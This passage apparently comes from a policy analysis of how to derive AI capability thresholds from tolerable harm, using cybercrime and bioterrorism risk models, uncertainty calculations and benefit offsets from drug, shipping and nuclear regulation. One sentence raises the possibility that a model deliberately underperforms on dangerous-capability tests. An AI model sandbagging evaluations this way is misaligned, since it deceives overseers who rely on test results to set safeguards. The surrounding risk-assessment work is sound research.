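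Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, because the method is new and using simulated experts is still experimental. They think the results can help defenders set priorities. Even that requires care, because in their results current AI had the largest effect on phishing by amateurs, yet neither test measures how well an AI model deceives people. The nine scenarios are too narrow to add up to a national or global total, so a government couldn't compare them with a limit on all cybercrime. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders don't react.

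### Starting from a stated ability

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, describe the dangerous ability directly, which avoids the problem of interpreting a test score. A worm is malware that spreads by itself from computer to computer. The hardest part of making a destructive one is finding what they call an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without anybody clicking on anything. In April 2017, hackers leaked several that the US National Security Agency had developed. Attackers soon used them in two worms, WannaCry, which caused roughly $1 billion of damage, and NotPetya, which caused roughly $10 billion.

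Researchers asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. The researchers' risk model implies that this would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm attack. The estimate assumes that anyone can download the AI model and use it without safeguards.

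It is easy to work backwards from a limit on damage to the share of hackers who gain the ability. If damage grows in proportion to that share, a limit of $1 billion a year corresponds to between 2.5% and 25% of hackers. The real uncertainty is greater than this tenfold range, because only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey and their intervals were wide. Checking an AI model against the limit would mean paying a large group of hackers for three months each.

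The median expert predicted that AI would reach this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster predicted 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved much better at developing exploits than earlier AI models.

### The fullest attempt at the calculation

Anterola and colleagues try to cover all cybercrime. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate what an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through an ordinary online interface.

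Take the theft of passwords by phishing. Without AI, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% chance of success and $10,000 of damage per success, which makes $80 billion. They then assume that AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

| Kind of attack | Losses without AI | Extra attempts | Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | Added losses |
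|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password phishing | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Fraud through business email | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
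| Four kinds of advanced attack | $90 billion | 2–5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The total of $67.9 billion is far above the $1 billion a year they use as a limit. The largest tolerable exposure factor (the share of the potential harm that remains under a given form of release, with public access as 1) is the limit divided by the harm under public access:

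$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015

The company would therefore have to remove 98.5% of the added harm, for example by checking users' identities and watching for misuse. Anterola and colleagues guess that filters on dangerous requests remove only about 40–55%, which leaves $39 billion. Harm would rise to $136 billion, double the initial estimate, if the company let anyone download the AI model, and fall to $0.32 billion, under the limit, if it admitted only vetted users. They assume that vetting stops nearly all amateurs but that states could often pose as legitimate customers, so the share of harm that remains ranges from 0.001 for amateurs to 0.09 for states.

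They call all these factors audit targets because nobody has measured them. The 1.5% also depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime. It would be 7.4% if that cost were $100 billion a year and 0.7% if it were $1 trillion. The conclusion that public access exceeds the limit is more robust, since the added harm is at least $13.6 billion anywhere in the interval.

The table doesn't follow the full equation for added harm, which subtracts all losses without AI from all losses with it. It counts only the extra attempts, as if existing criminals gained nothing from AI. If they also reached the higher success rates in the first six rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion, and the tolerable exposure factor would fall to 0.6%. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which would reduce the added harm and raise the tolerable exposure factor.

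### Why the limit does not lead to the proposed threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose the first complete attack on the simulated 32-step company network as their lowest threshold. This threshold does not follow from the $1 billion limit, so it is not a backward derivation.

The test result enters only two rows of the table, ransomware and data theft against large firms. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, which is where the 60% comes from. Everything else stays fixed. If p is the share of runs that an AI model completes, the calculation reduces to:

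added harm = $49.9 billion + p × $30 billion

An AI model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion a year in losses, nearly fifty times the $1 billion limit. Meeting that limit would require a completion rate p of about −1.6, which is impossible. The test can affect the decision only if the limit is between $49.9 billion and $79.9 billion, because every AI model fails under a lower limit and passes under a higher one.

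The exposure factor hardly depends on the test result either. An AI model that never finishes the test would have to stay below 2% of public exposure, compared with 1.5% for Mythos Preview. GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged fewer than 2 of the 32 steps, although with a smaller computing budget. By this calculation, it would need almost the same restrictions as Mythos Preview.

About 73% of the harm comes from amateurs and common criminals, whose phishing and fraud require little of the skill that the network tests. The $67.9 billion figure depends on the rows for these groups. If those rows are roughly right, a limit on total cybercrime requires a test of how well an AI model writes convincing fraudulent messages.

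Anterola and colleagues give two reasons for the threshold that don't depend on the dollar figures. They argue that the first completion of the attack marks a real change in ability, because no AI model released before 2026 had completed it, and that a yes-or-no line is easier to defend than an arbitrary rate such as 5%. These are good reasons to treat the first completion as a warning. But companies already use this kind of judgment to set thresholds, and it doesn't show how much harm to expect on either side of the line.

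The rule also has a statistical flaw. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero however many runs there are, so the requirement doesn't guard against a lucky run. An AI model that completes the attack 5% of the time would cross the threshold in 40% of tests with 10 runs and in over 99% of tests with 100 runs. They say the number of runs must be fixed beforehand, but how strict the threshold is then depends partly on that number.

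### Checking the numbers against each other

For a full attack on a large company's network, Anterola and colleagues obtain two very different chances of success. The simulated network gives 0.60. Multiplying the chances for each stage, borrowed from the ransomware scenario of Murray and colleagues, gives:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.084

They report the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it. It may be partly because the borrowed figures describe ransomware against smaller firms, while the simulated attack aims to take over a whole network. The simulation also lacks the defences of a real company, which suggests that 0.60 is too high. Elsewhere, they assume that criminals without AI succeed in half of such attacks, which fits poorly with 0.084.

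Using 0.084 would lower the total only from $67.9 billion to $52.4 billion, because the other rows make up most of it. It would matter much more for a limit on attacks against large firms alone. The added harm from those attacks would fall from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, and the tolerable exposure factor for a $1 billion limit would rise from about 6% to 40%.

A further mismatch concerns the limit itself. The $1 billion comes from a California law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly sum over millions of incidents. Anterola and colleagues say they use the legal figure only as a rough reference point. The choice matters, though, because the table gives almost the opposite answer when applied to single incidents. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cause $1 billion or more per success on average: disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks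 on a national scale. For these, the extra successes come to:

60 × 0.02 × 0.002 + 12 × 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0026 a year

That is one extra incident in about 380 years. Some attacks of other kinds would cost far more than their average, so the true rate should be higher. Still, the same AI model exceeds a yearly limit of $1 billion by a factor of 68 while adding almost nothing to the chance of a billion-dollar incident. A government would have to decide whether to limit yearly losses or the chance of such an incident before the calculation could help.

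The baseline for these rare attacks is also implausible. The table implies about six infrastructure attacks a year at $3 billion each and 1.2 national-scale attacks at $10 billion each. The second figure is equivalent to more than one NotPetya a year, although Halstead and Righetti consider NotPetya and WannaCry plausibly the costliest cyberattacks ever. The known attacks on power grids have been small. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a list of the institute's reports, a catastrophic cyberattack on the American grid would have to be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any on record.

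Such figures appear because Anterola and colleagues, as they explain, chose all ten rows to add up to $500 billion, so if one row is too high, another must be too low. Moving these two rows' $30 billion in losses to phishing would raise AI's added harm by about $7 billion without any change to the AI model.

### How quickly the test aged

Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because leading AI models solved about 93% of it. Less than a year earlier, Murray and colleagues had used a score of 55% to represent the best AI. Scores on the simulated network could still improve in July 2026, when the best average was 22 of its 32 steps, but they had also risen quickly.

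Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026 but did not finish the attack in any of its 10 runs. By April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both finished it in some of their runs, so they had crossed the lowest threshold three months before Anterola and colleagues proposed it. A yes-or-no threshold can't distinguish an AI model that finishes 2 runs in 10 from one that finishes all 10.

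Anterola and colleagues also proposed two higher thresholds. An AI model would cross the first by finding exploitable flaws on its own, and the second by breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. In July, they judged that AI systems had not crossed the second but had crossed the first for open-source software, citing a project that had found 203 previously unknown flaws. Two of the three thresholds had thus been crossed at the time of the proposal, so the next decision depended on the remaining one, which the dollar calculation does not help to set.

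The assumed number of attempts could also become outdated. The table allows for 5,000 extra ransomware attempts a year against large firms. If an AI model could carry out each one by itself for $200 of computing (an invented figure), all of them would cost $1 million, which a single criminal group might be able to afford. Anterola and colleagues warn that once AI can attack without human help, the number of attempts may depend on AI's capabilities rather than the number of criminals. Ten times as many extra attempts, with the same chance of success, would raise the added harm from ransomware against large firms from $12 billion to $120 billion a year.

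## How uncertain inputs move the derived threshold

Working back from tolerable harm means dividing a limit by several rough estimates, and an error in any of them goes straight into the capability threshold. The toy case hid this by using exact figures of 20 attempts a year and 50,000 deaths per successful attack. Suppose an analyst replaces them with four uncertain inputs (again invented):

| Input | Median | 90% interval |
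|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 2–200 |
| Share of the uplift seen in a trial that carries over to real attacks | 10% | 1–100% |
| Chance that a successful attack starts an epidemic | 10% | 1–100% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 5 million | 500,000–50 million |

The medians still multiply to 1,000,000, so a limit of 100 added deaths a year allows an AI model to raise the success rate in a trial by the same 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01 percentage points.

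Multiplying the high ends of all four intervals would give a result 10,000 times the median. But each input has a 1 in 20 chance of being above its interval, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all four are that high is 1 in 160,000. Usually some errors are high and others are low, so they partly cancel.

To find the real interval, the analyst takes logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. Each input's interval extends one power of ten either side of its median. If the inputs are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the widths of independent errors combine by adding their squares:

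√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 powers of ten

The product's 90% interval therefore runs from a hundredth of its median to 100 times it, and the tolerable rise could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 1 percentage point. Righetti saw similar widening among reviewers of his bioterrorism model. Their typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of people capable of an attack, 100 for the yearly chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

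### Mean harm and median harm

The figure of 0.01 points keeps the median harm within the limit. But a limit on expected deaths applies to the mean, which is much higher because a result 100 times the median raises the mean far more than a result one hundredth of the median lowers it.

For a lognormal input, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so for one of the four inputs:

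s = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

mean ÷ median = e^(1.40² ÷ 2) = 2.66

The means of independent inputs multiply, so expected harm is 2.66⁴, or about 50, times the median harm. Using expected harm instead of median harm therefore lowers the tolerable rise from 0.01 to 0.0002 percentage points. Two analysts who agreed about every input could publish thresholds that differ 50-fold if one used median harm and the other used expected harm.

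The mean is the right choice for a limit on expected deaths, but it depends heavily on unlikely combinations of inputs. In this example, the worst 1% of outcomes account for 68% of the expected harm. Some of those outcomes are impossible, because the lognormal curves give each of the two percentages a 5% chance of exceeding 100%. Capping both at 100% lowers the mean to about 31 times the median.

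The mean also depends on how wide an interval the analyst gives. If the product's interval were 300-fold each way instead of 100-fold, the median would stay the same but the mean would be eight times as high. Analysts can also make the interval too narrow. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range around the average value of each input, which leaves out the variation between attacks. They think their method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks, and would model the tails separately.

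### When inputs are high together

Errors cancel less often when they tend to go in the same direction. The table shows the effect of giving every pair of the four inputs the same correlation, measured on their logarithms.

| Correlation | Product's 90% interval, each side of the median | Mean as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 18-fold | 5 |
| 0 | 100-fold | 50 |
| 0.2 | 340-fold | 530 |
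| 0.5 | 1,450-fold | 18,000 |
| 1 | 10,000-fold | 6 million |

The means in the last rows are absurd because they come mostly from impossible values. But even a correlation of 0.2, which an analyst could easily overlook, raises the expected harm tenfold.

Attempts and success are the inputs most likely to be correlated, because people are more willing to try something that works. In Righetti's test of this effect, annual deaths stayed below 10,000 when only science graduates' laboratory success rose, from 1% to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their attempt rate rose, from 0.03 to 1 per million. When both rose, annual deaths exceeded 100,000. Murray and colleagues leave this link out of their calculations, although they acknowledge that more attackers might try as the chance of success rises.

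The correlation could also be negative. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would draw less-skilled people into the most advanced cyberattacks and that most of these newcomers would fail, so the average success rate would drop as the number of attempts rose.

Adding up many scenarios doesn't cancel out an error they share. Tests may understate what an AI model can do, either because testers fail to bring out all its capabilities or because the model deliberately underperforms. Every estimate that relies on those tests would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the probability that tests understate capabilities to matter more than any other input.

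### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Most published sensitivity analyses change one assumption at a time. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to an AI model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime losses, against a limit of $1 billion. The estimate is still $13.6 billion if today's losses are at the bottom of their interval, and $18.25 billion if defenders' use of AI cancels all the added harm from amateurs and common criminals.

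Making both changes together leaves about $3.7 billion of harm. If attacks on large firms also succeed 8.4% of the time instead of 60% (Anterola and colleagues obtained the two figures by different methods), the total falls to $0.55 billion, which is within the limit. But this assumes that defenders cancel all the harm from amateurs and common criminals. If they cancelled three quarters of it, about $3 billion would remain. The conclusion that public access exceeds the limit is therefore fairly solid, but less so than the separate tests suggest.

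A sensitivity analysis can also miss errors in the structure of the risk model. When Anterola and colleagues varied the two stages they considered bottlenecks, the 8.4% figure moved only between about 5% and 12%, a range that excludes the 60% given by another method.

### From success probability to months of progress

Developers test AI models for ability, so the distance between possible thresholds on a scale of ability is what matters in practice. If success rises steeply with ability, AI could quickly cross even a 10,000-fold range in tolerable success probability.

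Anterola and colleagues measure how fast AI capabilities are improving with Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's best model scored 145 in November 2025 and 161 in April 2026, a rate of about 44 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was about 16 points a year.

The range of 0.0001 to 1 percentage point spans four tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase in success corresponds to 5 points on the index, the range covers 20 points, or about five months at the recent rate.

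| Points needed for a tenfold rise in success | Whole range, at 44 points a year | Whole range, at 16 points a year | Gap between mean and median thresholds, at 44 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 5 | 5 months | 15 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 30 months | 5 months |
| 20 | 22 months | 60 months | 9 months |

Nobody has measured which row is right, and the answer probably differs between kinds of attack. Results on the simulated company network suggest a steep rise for cyberattacks. Claude Opus 4.6 finished none of its 10 runs in February 2026, and Mythos Preview, released two months later and 9 points higher on the index, finished 6 of 10. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, so the exact slope is unknown. Still, uncertainty about the threshold matters little when the whole range falls between two successive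 releases. Mythos Preview would probably have been the first Anthropic model to reach either a 30% or a 50% threshold.

Biology may be the opposite case, because forecasters expected slow progress. Those who predicted the laboratory trial expected novices' success with AI to rise from 7% in 2026 to 11% in 2030, or one percentage point a year. Running Righetti's model backwards gave limits between 0.04 and 9.5 points, and at that pace AI would take more than nine years to go from the lowest limit to the highest. Progress could easily be faster than they expected. If it isn't, the choice of threshold will determine how developers treat many generations of AI models.

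A fast crossing also limits the damage from a threshold that is too loose. Suppose a government sets its threshold where added deaths reach 10,000 a year instead of 100. If each tenfold rise in added deaths takes 5 points, AI gets from the right threshold to the wrong one in under three months, with about 490 expected added deaths in that time. If it takes 20 points, AI gets there in 11 months, with about 2,000 expected added deaths. Both estimates hold only if the developer then adds safeguards that work. A developer that has already let people download the model can't do that, so the deaths would continue at the higher rate.

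These conversions into months are rough because the rate of 44 points a year comes from two release dates less than five months apart, and a general index may not track a dangerous skill. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, but its lead in finding vulnerabilities was less clear.

### Choosing a threshold from a wide range

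One response is to choose a cautious percentile, so that harm stays within the limit in, say, 90% of the simulated results. Another is to divide the limit by a fixed safety margin. In the four-input example, these rules give very different thresholds:

| Rule | Tolerable rise, in percentage points | Chance that the true harm exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median harm within the limit | 0.01 | 50% |
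| Median harm within a tenth of the limit | 0.001 | 21% |
| 90th percentile within the limit | 0.0003 | 10% |
| Mean harm within the limit | 0.0002 | 8% |
| 95th percentile within the limit | 0.0001 | 5% |
| Every input set at its own 95th percentile | 0.000001 | 0.05% |

Here, the mean gives a slightly stricter threshold than the 90th percentile, so a government that caps expected deaths has less need for an extra margin. The last row shows the danger of choosing a cautious value for each input separately. Even though each choice looks prudent, together they make the threshold 100 times stricter than it would be using the 95th percentile of the result.

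A percentile rule rewards overconfidence, because an analyst who reports narrower intervals gets a looser threshold. A fixed margin avoids this, but it doesn't become stricter when the evidence is poor. If the same company chooses both the intervals and the rule, the fixed margin seems safer, provided someone sets it in advance.

A government could set several tiers rather than rely on one number, requiring an outside review near the strict end of the range, stronger safeguards at the middle and a halt at the loose end. This works only if AI takes long enough to get from one tier to the next. In the steepest row of the months table, a single release could pass all three. No practical trial could detect a rise as small as 0.0001 points, so the first tier would need some other trigger, such as a score on a written test.

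A less ambitious use of the calculation is to rank scenarios. Suppose one kind of attack is estimated to be ten times as harmful as another, and both estimates have 100-fold intervals. If their errors are independent, the ranking has a 72% chance of being right. If the two estimates share three of their four inputs, the shared errors cancel and the chance rises to 88%. Rankings of similar attacks are therefore more reliable than rankings of dissimilar ones, such as a computer worm and an epidemic.

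The calculation can also show which input is most worth measuring. In their nine cyberattack scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage all contributed about equally to the uncertainty. The uncertainty also grew in nearly every scenario as the assumed AI became more capable. When four inputs are equally uncertain, measuring one helps little, because learning it exactly narrows the result's interval only from 100-fold to 54-fold. If one input had a 100-fold interval and the other three had threefold intervals, learning the first exactly would narrow the result's interval from about 150-fold to 7-fold.

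It may be more useful to rank inputs by whether they could change the decision. Anterola and colleagues do this, and put the effectiveness of access controls near the top. If today's cybercrime losses are at the top of their interval, releasing Mythos Preview only to vetted users would add $0.63 billion a year, and the total would exceed the $1 billion limit if vetting worked half as well as they assume. An audit of how often criminals get through vetting would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of how much AI helps the most advanced attackers, because that help hardly affects the total.

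Finally, a government could drop the derivation and set the threshold by judgment. This is reasonable when different thresholds in the range would lead to different decisions and no affordable measurement would narrow the range, which seems true of biological attacks for now. The government would still not know how much harm its threshold allows.

### Whether such a model can justify anything

An analyst can get almost any threshold they want from a risk model with inputs this uncertain. Shifting each of four inputs by a factor of three in the direction the analyst prefers changes the threshold 81-fold, while every input and the result stay well inside their intervals. A company could therefore justify a release with the same model that a campaigner uses to argue for forbidding it.

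This can happen without dishonesty. For example, Anterola and colleagues attribute a large share of harm to amateurs and common criminals. They acknowledge that this share is a modelling choice, but it largely determines their total.

As with expert surveys, the reply is that unstated judgment contains the same errors, but outsiders can't tell which guesses to dispute. Righetti published an interactive version of his model so that readers could enter their own numbers. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but consistent yearly estimates show no change, the modelers have to look for the mistake.

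That check could work for cybercrime, where a tenfold rise would be hard to miss, but there are no yearly losses from engineered epidemics to compare with a prediction. But reviewers can look for bias across the inputs as a group. If the four errors are independent, the chance that every true value differs from its estimate by at least a factor of three in the convenient direction is about 1 in 460. A reviewer could reasonably suspect the whole set even if no single input stood out.

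The reply convinces me that developers should publish the calculation, but publishing it doesn't stop anyone from adjusting the inputs to fit a decision already made. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to set the inputs, and choose between the mean, median and a percentile, before the new AI model's test results are known.

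## Subtracting the benefits of AI from its harms

The same AI model may help both terrorists and doctors. Gross risk is the harm a model causes, and net risk is that harm minus the model's benefits. In the toy case, a government tolerates 100 added deaths a year from misuse. If the model prevented 1,000 deaths a year in hospitals, a limit on gross risk would still forbid it once misuse killed more than 100 people a year. A limit on net risk would allow up to 1,100 misuse deaths a year.

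### Three kinds of benefit

Some uses of AI prevent the very harm that other uses cause. A model that helps thieves break into banks can also help banks fix their software. Strictly speaking, this is not a subtraction at all, because the equation for added harm already compares a world with the model to a world without it, and defenders have the model too. An analyst who leaves them out has overestimated the attackers' chance of success. If d is the share of otherwise successful attacks that defenders' AI stops, the corrected equation is:

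added harm = (1 − d) × N₁ × p₁ × h₁ − N₀ × p₀ × h₀

Lives saved elsewhere, for instance through better diagnosis, need a term of their own. If B is the number of deaths the model prevents each year, the condition becomes:

added deaths − B ≤ L

With B at 1,000, the tolerable rise in an attacker's chance of success goes from 0.01 to 0.11 percentage points.

Economic gain can offset deaths only if someone puts a price on a life. If the gain is G dollars a year and preventing one death is worth V dollars, then:

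added deaths − B − G ÷ V ≤ L

*Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry* (Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen, 2015) found official values of V between $0.1 million and $9.1 million. Even at $9.1 million, a gain of $100 billion a year, about 0.1% of the world's income, would offset about 11,000 deaths. A limit of 100 deaths would therefore restrict very little if economic gains were counted.

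### Defence against cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues left defensive uses of AI out of their $67.9 billion estimate of the harm from public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, then tested whether including them would change their conclusion. About $49.65 billion of the total comes from amateurs and common criminals, against whom they think defensive AI is most mature, though they say this is their own judgment and not a measurement. Reducing that part by 25%, 50%, 75% or even 100% still leaves the total far above their $1 billion limit, so they stand by their verdict against public access.

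But they apply the discount only to the crime that AI adds. A better email filter also stops attacks that would have happened without AI. In their figures, the same criminals cause $260 billion of losses without AI, and therefore about $310 billion with it. The last column below applies the discount to the full $310 billion.

| Share of common cybercrime that defenders' AI prevents | Added losses if it stops only the extra crime | Added losses if it stops existing crime too |
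|---|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion | $67.9 billion |
| 10% | $62.9 billion | $36.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion | −$9.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion | −$86.9 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion | −$164.3 billion |

On this reading, public access would reduce total losses if defenders' AI prevented more than about 22% of common cybercrime. The break-even share doubles to about 44% if existing criminals also succeed more often with AI. Only prevention that depends on public access to this model should count, since banks and email providers already use older AI and could get the new model as vetted customers. A fifth of all common cybercrime seems a lot for public access alone to prevent. But nobody has measured how much it would prevent, so the conclusion is less certain than the original offsets suggest.

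Anterola and colleagues argue that defenders are likely to do well against common crime because the largest cloud companies already run defensive AI across their services, and defenders can see patterns across many attacks that no single attacker sees.

Against more skilled attacks, an AI model that can write exploits can also help defenders find and patch flaws, detect intrusions and respond to them. Maintainers could repair the 203 flaws that one AI project found in open-source software, but criminals who found the same flaws first could exploit them. Patches also can't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake website, and password phishing and email fraud make up half of the $67.9 billion.

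Timing can matter as much as the size of the benefit. A criminal can use a model on the day of its release, while a company has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and install it on every machine. Suppose defenders' AI takes six months to start working and then prevents 30% of common cybercrime, which by the figures above would make public access worth $25 billion a year. The world would lose about $34 billion in the first six months and need another 16 months to make up the loss. If a new model gave criminals another head start every few months, defenders might never catch up. Developers can shorten that head start by giving defenders the model first.

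AI might speed up vaccine design and so reduce deaths from each successful biological attack, but people would still die while factories made the doses. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

### How regulators of drugs, ships and reactors treat benefits

Drug regulators openly weigh benefits against harms. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it, so a cancer drug may have side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. Trials measure benefits and harms in the same group of people. Patients who take the risk also stand to benefit and can refuse the drug, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI.

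Shipping rules go further and derive the tolerable number of deaths from economic value. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, explain the method, which starts from a simple product:

tolerable deaths a year = q × revenue

Here q is the ratio of deaths to revenue for airlines, because passenger ships have too few large accidents to give a stable average. In 2012, aircraft accidents killed 414 people, and airlines earned about $561 billion from passengers. That gives 0.73 deaths per billion dollars. A ferry that carries 1,000 passengers and earns $50 million a year is therefore allowed an average of 0.0365 deaths a year, or one every 27 years.

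To penalise large accidents, they convert this average into an F-N line of slope −1. Expected deaths on such a line equal its height multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/1,000, which comes to about 7.5. The height is therefore:

0.0365 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 0.005 fatal accidents a year

Risk is intolerable above a line ten times higher, and negligible below a line ten times lower.

The same ratio gives a benchmark of 37 deaths a year and an intolerable level of 365 for a hypothetical AI company with revenue of $50 billion a year. The airline ratio from the early 1990s, 5.1 deaths per billion dollars, would give a benchmark of 255. The ratio fell sevenfold because flying became safer and airlines earned much more.

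Revenue is also an odd measure of benefit. Between the two versions of the ferry calculation, the estimated ticket revenue per passenger rose from $8,200 to $50,000 a year, which nearly cancelled the effect of the stricter airline ratio. The report describes this change as a fall in revenue, but its figures show a rise. Higher fares can raise the number of deaths considered tolerable without making passengers better off. Revenue may instead understate AI's benefits, since Koessler and colleagues note that company revenue may not reflect fundamental scientific advances.

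Spouge and colleagues consider the shipping method more advanced than the criteria in other industries, but would treat its limits as guidelines. The wider procedure, Formal Safety Assessment, is still in use. *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), from IACS, the association of ship-classification societies, recommends making the procedure more visible. Shipping criteria also cap the yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for a crew member and 1 in 10,000 for a passenger, however much money the ship makes.

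American nuclear law requires a minimum level of safety regardless of cost. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule that it would order safety improvements at existing plants only if the benefits justified the costs. The rule exempted improvements needed for "adequate protection", the standard that the Atomic Energy Act requires, but the NRC intended to apply the cost test whenever it revised its view of what adequate protection meant. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider costs. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected that broad claim but struck down the rule. It held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and enforce it, without considering cost. The NRC may weigh costs only for safety beyond that level.

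The distinction still mattered in April 2026, when the NRC set an end date for a rule that makes reactor applicants assess the effects of an aircraft crash. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026), the agency said that adequate protection did not require the rule and that its safety benefit did not justify its costs. Critics replied that the NRC had undervalued the benefit. Under the 1987 ruling, the NRC may consider costs here only because the rule goes beyond adequate protection.

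Benefits are still relevant when there is a floor, since the safest number of reactors is zero and the court said that adequate protection is not absolute protection. Koessler and colleagues recommend that regulators consider benefits when they set a risk threshold, allowing more risk from a more useful technology. They suggest that the common advice to ignore benefits once a risk is unacceptable applies to the later step of checking an activity against the threshold. This order is useful for AI because a company whose model fails the test can't then justify it by claiming a larger benefit.

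### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have asked the same question about the largest possible harm. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI raises consumption per person by a fraction g each year but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

The value of a year of life, v, is measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the yearly gain is 10% of consumption and the expected loss is 6%, so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop immediately.

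As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so v rises. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, society should stop once v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society stops after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, it stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown 57% and the cumulative chance of extinction is 4%.

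In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. The highest risk worth taking, δ*, depends on total wellbeing U, with future years discounted:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI)

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
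| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. The benefit of living longer has no such limit. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The value of future life is then proportional to 1 ÷ (1% + 1%) = 50 without AI and 1 ÷ (1% + 0.5%) = 67 with it. Ignoring any extra consumption, this increase justifies up to a 25% chance of losing everything.

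Discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk, which can exceed 90%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that discounting is decisive, because enough of it can make faster growth now outweigh certain extinction later.

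Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% made up and doesn't claim to say whether society should stop AI. The models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, which many would reject. They also omit safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower, although Jones notes that waiting may be best. They compare having AI with not having it, but deriving a capability threshold would require knowing how both growth and risk change with each increase in capability. Longer lives offset deaths far more convincingly than money does, and this also applies to ordinary misuse.

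### Whether to subtract at all

A gross limit, which counts a model's harms but not its benefits, can increase total deaths. If a model prevents 1,000 deaths a year and its misuse causes 200, banning it to enforce a gross limit of 100 deaths a year results in 800 more deaths a year than allowing it. Those deaths matter as much as deaths from an attack, even though nobody will report them as the result of a policy. Societies already accept similar trade-offs, such as allowing ambulances that sometimes kill pedestrians because they save more lives than they take.

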